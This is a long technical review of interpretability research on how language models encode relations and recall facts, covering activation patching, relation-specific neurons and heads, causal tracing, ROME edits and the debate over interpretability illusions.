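In a third experiment, which they call relation rewriting, they inserted a relation into ordinary questions. For example, inserting the activations for "capital of" into "What is the currency of Germany?" should make the model answer "Berlin". The inserted relation determined the answer in about 87% of cases for capitals, 90% for currencies and 72% for the true names of superheroes.

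These rates don't show how easily an edit can replace one trained fact with another. The researchers built the questions by combining each entity with 100 relations, which included "the taste of", "the viscosity of" and "the buoyancy of" but not "capital of", "currency of" or "language of". Many of the questions therefore made little sense, and the model had no well-learned answer to them for the edit to overcome. Turning "The viscosity of Germany" into a question about the capital may be easier than doing the same to "The currency of Germany".

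They compared the edit with adding a correction to the prompt, such as "Actually, I am asking the capital city". The correction worked in at most 16% of cases, which is surprisingly low for a model trained to follow instructions. The low rate may reflect how they scored the answers more than how well the model understood the correction.

The result also depends on the wording of the question. In the main template, the entity comes before the relation. When Wang and colleagues put the relation first, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is", the relation's effect still appeared before the entity's, but the gap was much smaller. "The capital of France is" also puts the relation first, so its last token may not have a clear range of layers that contain only the relation. For grammatical relations, such as a verb and its past tense, the entity's effect came first.

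Even in the most favourable layers, it is unclear how specific the moved information is. When the researchers converted the last token's activation at layer 16 directly into words, the question about the capital of France gave "city", "cities" and "London". The activation might therefore encode only "answer with a city", while the entity determines which city. Testing "capital of" against "largest city of", for countries where the answers differ, would show whether the activation encodes the specific relation. The closest comparison in the data is between a superhero's true name and a superhero's enemy, both of which are names. Inserting either relation worked in over 70% of cases, so the activations probably encode more than "answer with a name", but they may encode only the kind of name, since heroes' real names look different from villains' names.

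### Neurons and attention heads

Ablation can show whether particular components matter more for one relation than for others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for neurons, the individual units of MLP layers, whose output is high for questions about one relation and low for questions about others. They studied 12 relations in two Llama-2 models. For each relation, they selected 3,000 neurons, out of about 836,000 in the smaller model, and set their outputs to zero.

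Zeroing the neurons found in the search lowered accuracy on new questions about that relation in most cases, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. These questions were about different entities from those in the search, so the neurons can't just store facts about particular people or companies. Most of the neurons were in the middle layers. Zeroing them also affected answers in five other languages, although the search had used only English.

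The neurons act together. Zeroing 3,000 neurons made the smaller model fail on 103 questions that it had answered correctly with 1,000 zeroed. When Liu and colleagues zeroed only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of those questions. Relations also differed in how many neurons they depended on. Zeroing 50 neurons reduced accuracy on star constellations from 80% to 50%, whereas accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% with 50,000 zeroed.

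These neurons are only loosely "relation-specific". The sets for "mother of" and "father of" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, partly because the two relations share many entities in the dataset. Zeroing the neurons for a person's sport also reduced accuracy on the position they play. Zeroing one relation's neurons sometimes raised accuracy on another relation. In the smaller model, accuracy on questions about mothers rose when the researchers zeroed the neurons for any of five other relations.

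The experiment also only disables a relation, so it doesn't show whether activating the neurons for "headquarters of" during a question about a CEO would make the model name a city. Activating a relation representation in the sense of the relation index would have to change the answer in this way.

The same question of specificity applies to attention heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to repeat words from earlier in the prompt even when they don't answer the question. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence is true but makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word. Earlier work found heads whose removal reduces this effect and described them as largely specific to one relation.

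Zheng and Shi searched for such heads in Llama-3.1-8B with 19 types of relation. They measured the difference between the logits of "Beijing" and "Tokyo" and calculated how much of the lost difference an ablation restores:

recovery = (difference after ablation − difference with the distracting sentence) / (difference without the sentence − difference with it)

If the distracting sentence lowers the difference from 5 to 3 and ablation raises it to 4, the recovery is 0.5. A recovery above 1 means that the difference favours "Beijing" more after ablation than it did with the original question.

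Ablating 80 heads found by a search over all the relations gave an average recovery of 1.464. Searching separately for each relation gave 1.404, so the specialised search had no overall advantage. The separate searches found many of the same heads, and the heads they rarely found had almost no effect, with a recovery of 0.082.

The sets of heads were still somewhat specialised. After adjusting for how easy each relation was to restore, a set did best on the relation used to find it (+0.512), slightly better than average on related ones (+0.069) and slightly worse on unrelated ones (−0.054). When Zheng and Shi excluded the 80 shared heads and took the next best 80 for each family of relations, recovery was still 0.959. Many different sets of heads can therefore reduce the copying, and a set found with data about capitals doesn't necessarily deal only with capitals.

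These heads affect copying from the prompt and may have no role in recalling "Beijing". The result still matters for the search for relation representations, because an experiment on only one relation can't show that the components it finds are specific to that relation.

### Suppressing "capital" in a two-step question

Researchers can use a question that needs two facts to check whether editing the relation leaves the entity unchanged. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model has to identify the state containing Dallas as Texas and recall the capital of Texas.

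They trained a second model that uses 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. They labelled the features by the texts that activate them and grouped those with related meanings. In this prompt, one group corresponds to the word "capital", another to Texas, and a third, "say a capital", makes the names of capitals more likely as the next word.

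The researchers then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is a stronger edit than ablation:

| Suppressed group | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" became weaker, and "Texas" hardly changed |
| "Say a capital" | The model gave a completion that was not a capital |
| "Dallas" | "Texas" became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals |

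The entity and the relation thus follow partly separate paths before they combine, as in the account of stated facts that Dai and colleagues proposed. For facts learned in training, however, the features along these paths represent meanings, so the features for "capital" would be no use for an arbitrary relation that came first in a text.

Lindsey and colleagues also swapped one entity for another. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". They did not swap the relation in this example, such as by replacing "capital" with "largest city". Suppressing "capital" shows that the model's answer depends on the relation, but not that a researcher can replace it with a chosen one.

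The evidence comes from one prompt, and the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of the effects on other features follow automatically from how they applied the edits. The researchers regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

### The kind of answer and the particular answer

A correct answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" must be a city, and it must be the right city, "Madrid". Work on negation suggests that models handle these two requirements partly separately. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared such questions with versions that contain "not", for which any city other than Madrid, such as "Paris", is a good answer.

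The eight models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, often repeated their original answer despite the negation, in 37% to 71% of the cases where that answer had been correct. When they changed the answer, the new one belonged to the same category in 87% to 98% of cases.

Yoon and colleagues then looked for the cause, mainly in Gemma 3-12B-IT. The negation first affected the words that specify the category ("the capital of") in layers 8 to 11. It then reached the last token through these and other words in layers 22 to 25. At the last token, it shifted the activation in a similar direction for different questions. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

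In later layers, some attention heads retrieved "Madrid" less strongly, others added more information about the category, and MLP neurons promoted an alternative such as "Paris". The researchers used distributed alignment search and found that negation largely preserves category information but changes the preference among candidates.

"Paris" is in the right category, but it isn't the capital of Spain or the answer to any other obvious question about Spain. A researcher who counted every new city as a success would mistake this for a change of relation. An edit that changes the relation has to produce the specific attribute that the new relation gives for that entity. Switching from "capital of" to "currency of" changes both the category and the candidate. Only the candidate changes when the switch is from "mother of" to "father of", or from "manufactured in" to "designed in", so information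 about the category doesn't help the model.

### Stated and trained facts compared

Some prompts contradict a fact the model learned in training. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo before asking for the capital. The model's top prediction was the true answer in 2% of cases. When the researchers applied the relation's linear map to the entity's activation at its last mention, the true answer came first in 54% of cases and was among the top three in 71%. They could often recover the true answer from the activation even when the model repeated the false one.

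The main interventions differ in what they edit and in what counts as success:

| Study | Type of fact | Edit | Token | Result | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Stated | Shift along five directions | Attribute in the example, or last token | Logits move towards another relation's attribute | Not reported |
| Zhou | Stated | Ordinal vector for the facts' new places | Last token | Attribute of the same person's other relation | 61.6% in Qwen, 19.9% in Gemma, 0.6% in Llama |
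| Wang and colleagues | Trained | Replace whole activations, up to layers 9–17 | Last token | Same entity's attribute for the inserted relation | 82–91% |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Trained | Add a vector computed from the linear map | Last token of the entity | Another entity's attribute for the same relation | Varies by relation |
| Liu and colleagues | Trained | Set 3,000 neurons to zero | All tokens | Lower accuracy on the relation | Most relations tested |
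| Lindsey and colleagues | Trained | Suppress the "say a capital" features | Not a single chosen token | Completion that is not a capital | One prompt |

Wang and colleagues replaced whole activations, whereas Dai and colleagues changed only a few directions, so the high rates for trained facts don't mean that their relations are easier to steer. A fairer comparison is Zhou's experiment with whole activations from a different list, in which the models answered with the fact at the copied place in 51% to 81% of cases. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a small subspace of the last token's activation is enough to move a relation.

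The two kinds of edit should also have different effects when a text introduces its relations in an unusual order. Suppose a researcher saves the last token's activation from a question about where a table was designed, in a story that introduces "designed in" second. The researcher then inserts it into a question about a lamp, in a story that introduces "designed in" first and "manufactured in" second. If the activation carries the relation's meaning, as it appears to for trained facts, the model should name the country where the lamp was designed. If it carries a relation index, the model should name the country where the lamp was manufactured.

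## Where a fact is stored and where it is retrieved

Saying that a model "stores" a fact at a particular token and layer can mean several things. When an edit there changes the model's answer, what we can conclude about storage depends on which meaning we use.

### Four meanings of "stored"

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". It could store this fact in any of four senses:

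| Sense of "stored" | In this example | What steering could show | What steering could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held in weights | Training set some weights so that the model can produce "Paris" | The same weights turn a different activation into a different answer | Which weights hold the fact |
| Written into an activation | At some layer, the activation at "Tower" contains information about Paris | Later layers respond to a change at this token and layer | Which component wrote the information |
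| Carried between tokens | Attention moves the information from "Tower" to the final "of" | A change at "Tower" reaches the answer | Which heads carry it, unless the researcher also blocks some of them |
| Selected for output | The model gives the tower's city instead of its height or its engineer | The edited activation helps determine which attribute the model gives | Whether that activation contains the attribute itself |

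A fact can be stored in one of these senses but not in another. For example, when Hernandez and colleagues showed GPT-J prompts that gave a false capital for a country, the country's activation often still contained the true capital, but the model did not select it.

Relation-index steering changes which attribute the model selects. In the story about the table and the brush, shifting the index at "Australia" should change the model's answer from "China" to "France". If the story instead said that the brush was designed in Norway, the same shift should produce "Norway". The weights are identical in both cases, so they can't store the brush's country of design. The country is in the prompt, and the index is a retrieval key, a value in an activation that the model uses to find the right attribute.

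The experiments of Dai and colleagues therefore locate a retrieval key for facts stated in the story. They provide no direct evidence about which weights store facts learned in training. Some weights must assign and match the indices, but they implement a general procedure that works for any country the story mentions. Researchers have used other methods to find where a model stores facts learned in training.

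### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that looks for the activations a model needs to recall a trained fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran a model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
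2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the entity's tokens before the first layer. The model loses information about the entity and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

They then calculated how much of the correct answer's probability the restored activation brings back:

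indirect effect = probability after restoring one activation − probability in the corrupted run

The experiment used 1,000 facts and GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the last token of the entity's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

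A restored activation might help only by identifying the entity as the Space Needle, without containing anything about Seattle. To examine what happens next, Meng and colleagues restored an activation but held the MLP outputs at the same token in their corrupted state. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs in their corrupted state instead produced no such pattern. The low-layer activations apparently identify the entity, and the middle MLP layers use them to produce the information needed for the answer.

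Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer detects the entity and adds some of that entity's properties to the activation, and that attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated properties to the last token of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

Tracing edits activations, so Meng and colleagues needed another test for weights. They developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that converts a key into a value. These keys represent entities and are unrelated to the keys in attention. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME works as follows:

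1. It finds the key. The researchers run 50 short random texts that end with "Space Needle" and average the numbers that enter W at the last token of the name.
2. It finds the value. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes "Paris" the likely answer when it replaces the MLP layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
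3. It changes W so that the key produces the new value.

The formula for the last step is:

new W = W + Λ × (C⁻¹ × key)ᵀ

Λ = (new value − W × key) / ((C⁻¹ × key)ᵀ × key)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new W by the key cancels the denominator and gives exactly the new value. The effect on other entities depends on how similar their keys are to the edited one. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so that C⁻¹ has no effect, and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). An entity with the key (0.6, 0.8) then receives 60% of the change, while one with the key (0, 1) receives none. In practice, C⁻¹ reduces the update along directions that many keys share.

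The second step is a kind of activation steering, because it makes the model favour "Paris" before any weight has changed. The third step changes the weights so that they produce the same vector whenever the name occurs. A successful edit therefore shows that an MLP layer can store a fact, but not that the edited layer stored the original one.

ROME worked well on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test such edits. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar entities that the edit should not affect, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. The edits work in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's location doesn't change the model's answer to a prompt about Seattle's iconic landmark.

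The researchers also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over to rephrased prompts best when made at the last token of the entity's name and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts.

### Three stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the attribute gets from the entity's name to the answer. They used GPT-2 and GPT-J, with about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each. Their main tool, attention knockout, stops one token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several consecutive layers. They described recall as a three-stage process.

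The model first adds information about the entity to the activation at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues converted this activation into words at each layer and took the 50 highest-ranked. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of these 50 words that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of early MLP layers to zero at this token reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

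Next, information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt. Blocking the last token's attention to the words outside the entity's name lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the name lowered the probability by up to 60%, but this effect appeared in later layers. The relation thus arrives before the entity's attributes, as the experiments with transplanted relation states also suggest.

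Finally, attention extracts the attribute. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, the final answer ranked first in the attention output at the last token in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the entity's activation, so attention does more than copy the highest-ranked word.

Some of the extracting heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head mapped the entity to its attribute. If this is right, the attention weights store some of the factual knowledge that Meng and colleagues attributed to MLP layers. However, converting activations and weights into words is approximate, and Geva and colleagues warn that it is least reliable in early layers.

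*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) complicates the account of the extraction stage by describing "relation heads", which attend from the last token to the words for the relation and raise the scores of many attributes that fit it, whatever the entity. In a prompt about a capital, such a head would raise the scores of capitals in general. Patching the strongest relation heads did not reduce performance on average. This indicates that their output hardly depends on the entity, although preliminary results suggest this is less true of larger models. The model may therefore arrive at "Paris" by adding separate contributions from the relation and the entity instead of looking the answer up in one place.

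### Does tracing predict where editing works?

Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing both gave their best results in the middle layers on average, but this doesn't show that the two agree for individual facts. If they do, each fact should be easier to edit at the layer where tracing locates it, such as layer 5 for one fact and layer 17 for another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction.

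They selected 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the MLP layers, restoring five adjacent layers at a time. They measured the result as a fraction of the loss:

tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise)

In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

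They then applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured the success of each edit:

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − its probability before) / (1 − its probability before)

The tracing effect and the rewrite score were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

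These percentages make the contrast look sharper than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation between layers probably comes from that one layer, and there was little other variation for tracing to predict. But the high scores also count against the idea that a fact has to be edited where it is stored. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing at layer 6 changed them.

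One possible reply is that inserting a false fact is the wrong test, because the location of the old fact may matter only for erasing or strengthening it. Hase and colleagues anticipated this and tried four other tasks, with four editing methods:

- making the model give the answer it gives when the entity is noisy;
- erasing the true answer;
- making the true answer more probable;
- making the model give the true answer even though the entity is noisy.

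Across all the tasks and methods, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in the last task, which most resembles tracing, but it was weak even there. A second dataset, GPT-2 XL and another way of locating facts gave similar results. All the tests used short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters.

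A better defence of causal tracing is that it identified the right token. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that ROME works better at the last token of the entity's name than at other tokens. They conclude that tracing shows which activations carry a fact, which is a different question from where an edit can change it.

The result also undermines Meng and colleagues' conjecture less than it undermines their confirmation of it. If any middle layer could store any fact, which layer currently stores it should make little difference to an edit. Hase and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

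### How an edit can succeed where the fact is not stored

Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Suppose MLP layers 5, 6 and 7 each raise the logit of "Seattle" by 2, and layer 12 contributes nothing to the answer. If an edit to layer 12 raises the logit of "Paris" by 9, the model answers "Paris". The weights in layers 5 to 7 are unchanged and still raise the logit of "Seattle" by a total of 6.

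If this explanation is right, the old fact should sometimes reappear when something weakens the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) discusses earlier work which found that edited models can return to the original fact when they receive adversarial prompts. That work attributed the failures partly to the activation at the last token of the entity's name in early layers, and partly to certain attention heads in later layers. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) lists such "superficial editing" among the field's unsolved problems.

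Even a comparison with random locations can mislead. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines attention heads that an earlier method had linked to truthfulness. With a simple edit, these heads looked very different from random ones. The researchers then searched for the best possible edit at these heads, and the result matched the effect of training the whole model for truthfulness. The same search at 16 random heads often worked just as well, so the success at the chosen heads was no evidence that truthfulness is located there.

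This study concerns truthfulness rather than facts, but the lesson applies to the relation index. The equivalent test would optimise an edit at tokens that have no role in the proposed mechanism. If such an edit could also turn "China" into "France", then a successful edit at "Australia" would be weak evidence of where the model stores the index.

Examining what an edit changes inside the model doesn't settle where a fact is stored either. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) edited Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several MLP layers. It then compared the model's active features before and after the edit. The features that disappeared were concentrated at the last token of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25, although this kind of edit targets the entity's name.

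In 500 such edits, 96.2% of the features in the edited model's graph had become more active. After Friedman and Song discarded changes no larger than those on control prompts about other entities, 14.0% remained, so most of the differences were not specific to the edited fact. The features also come from a tool that was trained on the unedited model and describes the edited one less accurately.

### Which older claims hold in newer models

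Later work also finds that the last token of the entity's name is important. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to four models, including LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four have an early site at that token, mainly in MLP layers, and a late site at the answer's position, mainly in attention. The early peak is lower in LLaDA and Dream, even for facts that the models predict with similar confidence, so recall appears more distributed in those two models.

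*SCAN* (2026) attributes a larger role to the last token. It identified the internal features that contributed to the answers to 1,000 CounterFact prompts in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, and about half of these features were at the last token. This is compatible with the tracing results, because a feature can contribute by selecting or promoting an answer that the model retrieved elsewhere.

#### MLP layers or attention

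It is less certain that early and middle MLP layers contribute most to factual recall. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts each. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs had a large effect, as in the original study. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had a larger effect than restoring early MLP outputs.

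However, when Choe and colleagues kept early attention outputs corrupted, recall in the Qwen and DeepSeek models barely dropped. They argue that this procedure doesn't suppress attention enough, and report that setting its outputs to zero supports their conclusion. Redundancy could also explain the mismatch, because restoring an output can be enough to recover a fact that the model could also recover without it. The study of diffusion models also found an early attention effect in Qwen, but it was weaker than the MLP effect. The older claim therefore holds for GPT and LLaMA models, while the evidence on Qwen is mixed.

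#### One layer or many

The idea that a single layer holds each fact has fared worst. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity before the model can answer. They tested 2,000 facts each in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the method works as follows:

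1. Find the earliest layer after which the entity's activations need no more processing. The researchers copy the activations from one layer into all later layers and check that the answer is still "German".
2. Starting from the entity's initial vectors, skip as many layers as possible. The skipped layers receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English".
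3. If the model still answers "German", accept the jump and repeat from the new layer.

In this example, the initial vectors could go straight to layer 4 but not to layer 5, and the next jump went from layer 4 to layer 8.

On average, the entity needed no further processing after about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen, which agrees with the earlier finding that enrichment happens early. But the paths contained an average of 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial vectors as one, so several layers had to contribute. The title's "non-contiguous" fits Qwen better, since 78.6% of its paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% in LLaMA.

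Most of these prompts name the relation before the entity, so the entity's activations can already contain information about the relation. Some of the necessary layers may therefore be selecting Merkel's mother tongue from among her attributes instead of retrieving it from the weights.

The entity's final activation was often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only that activation to the later layers and replaced the entity's activations at earlier layers, LLaMA failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Later tokens had evidently drawn on those earlier activations too. A fact can therefore move between tokens in several steps rather than in a single extraction stage.

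Hochman and colleagues also found a second path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much later, at about layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. The depth depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of the entity's own earlier activation instead of Bill Gates's, the second paths ended at about layers 18 and 21.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* asks how ROME can override a fact by changing one layer when the model can retrieve that fact by several routes. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds because it intervenes at a necessary step in processing the entity, whether or not the fact is stored there. The additive explanation is instead that a backup route protects a fact against removal but doesn't stop an edit from adding a stronger signal for a different answer.

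Hochman and colleagues found these second paths by intervening, so it is unclear whether models use them in normal operation. They note that the deeper paths could be leftovers from training. Their search took the longest possible jump at each step instead of testing every combination of layers, so it probably missed other paths.

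## Does a changed answer show that the model uses the subspace?

An edit can change a trained fact at a layer that does not store it. In the same way, shifting the relation index could change an answer even if the model normally finds the attribute by other means. The argument that the model does use the index has five premises:

1. An observer can decode the index from the subspace.
2. Editing the index changes the answer as predicted.
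3. Random edits do not.
4. The edited activation is one that the model could produce by itself.
5. No other account predicts the same results.

Therefore, the model uses this subspace to retrieve the attribute. An experimenter can directly observe the results described in premises 1 to 3. The conclusion also needs premise 4 because it is about runs without any edit, and premise 5 because it specifies one mechanism among several.

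Dai and colleagues provide much more evidence for some premises than for others:

| Premise | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decoding | Near-perfect fit with a few components, in two models and five domains | Strong for generated stories |
| 2. Predicted change | Original answer's logit falls, expected answer's logit rises | Good for logits, unclear for the answers themselves |
| 3. Random edits | Random directions hardly reduce accuracy in the perturbation test | Partial, since this is a different edit from steering |
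| 4. Natural state | No direct test | Open |
| 5. No rival account | Reordered stories count against pure order of mention | Weak, since relation meaning remains a rival |

### How an edit can work through an unused direction

The first three premises can all be true of a direction the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch along a direction.

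Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first encodes a feature, with 1 for one value and −1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The output equals the second coordinate, which is always 0. The two natural activations are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both give an output of 0.

Suppose we now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The activations have components of 0.71 and −0.71 along this direction, so the patch moves the second activation 1.41 units along it. This adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1).

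| What the patch replaces in (−1, 0) | Result | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Position along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch has an effect. It uses variation in the first coordinate to change the second, which influences the output, although the two coordinates are unrelated in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected, the second dormant, and the misleading result an interpretability illusion.

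A probe could decode the feature perfectly from the position along the diagonal, so premise 1 holds. The patch changes the output, so premise 2 holds if that was the predicted change. Premise 3 also holds, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, patching along a random direction would typically move the dormant coordinate by only about 0.0005, compared with 1 for the diagonal. A random control therefore shows that the chosen direction has an unusual effect, but the direction can have that effect because it is illusory.

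Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the model has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

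They used DAS to train one direction inside that MLP layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each patch was meant to make the model answer "John". They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A reduction above 100% means that the model favours "John" on average.

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
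| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction shows the same pattern as the diagonal. Its effect mostly disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly favours the original answer. The layer has many disconnected directions because it converts 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

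The residual stream is a better place to look for a subspace that the model uses. Every direction there mattered to at least one later component, so the researchers removed only the part of the trained direction that three important attention heads do not use. Most of the effect remained. They also calculated the direction to which those heads are most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

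Dai and colleagues steered the residual stream, which makes their result more like the success case. However, they measured steering by its effect on logits, which can be misleading. The MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference but changed about one answer in 24. Comparing the directions PLS found with the attention heads would also help. If the heads that matter at the last token are sensitive to those directions, the directions are unlikely to work only through a dormant pathway.

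### Trained facts and rank-one edits

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect with facts GPT-2 XL had learned in training. For a pair of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they trained a direction in an MLP layer that made the model answer "Rome" to the first prompt. The effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation made almost no difference.

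They then connected these patches with ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues for writing a new fact into an MLP layer's second matrix, W. ROME makes a rank-one edit, which adds the product of one column of numbers, a, and one row, bᵀ:

new W = W + a × bᵀ

For an activation x that enters W, this edit adds (bᵀ × x) × a to the layer's output. An edit to the activation can do almost the same without changing the weights:

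edited x = x − (vᵀ × x) × v

This adds −(vᵀ × x) × Wv to the output. The two edits match if Wv points in the direction of a and −vᵀ × x rises and falls with bᵀ × x. One vector v can satisfy both conditions because W maps many directions to zero. Adding any combination of these disconnected directions to v leaves Wv unchanged, so we can choose one that makes v respond to the right activations.

Makelov and colleagues calculated such a vector, with no limit on its length, for each ROME edit in a set. In layers 20 to 35, its effect closely matched that of ROME. When they removed the disconnected part, the rewrite score, which measures how much an edit raises the new answer's probability, fell below 0.001. Conversely, they showed that for every patch along one direction in an MLP layer, there is a rank-one edit with the same effect at that token.

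This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works at layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact. The edit can create a pathway from the entity's name to the new answer even if the layer played no role in recalling the old one. That is acceptable if the aim is to change the fact, and becomes an illusion only if the researcher infers that the layer stored the fact.

### The reply to the illusion argument

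Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that these effects reflect how networks represent information.

Their main objection concerns the test of removing the disconnected part. They applied this test to a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output is therefore always x, and the third number carries it there.

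Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches from a run with input 5. Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. The first patch is the faithful one, but Wu and colleagues found that it fails the removal test. Removing the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of only 1.8.

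That figure depends on the vector's length. The remaining vector has length 0.45, but patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. After rescaling it to length 1, the patch gives 5, so the faithful direction passes. Wu and colleagues wrote that rescaling would increase the discrepancy, but in this network rescaling removes the discrepancy.

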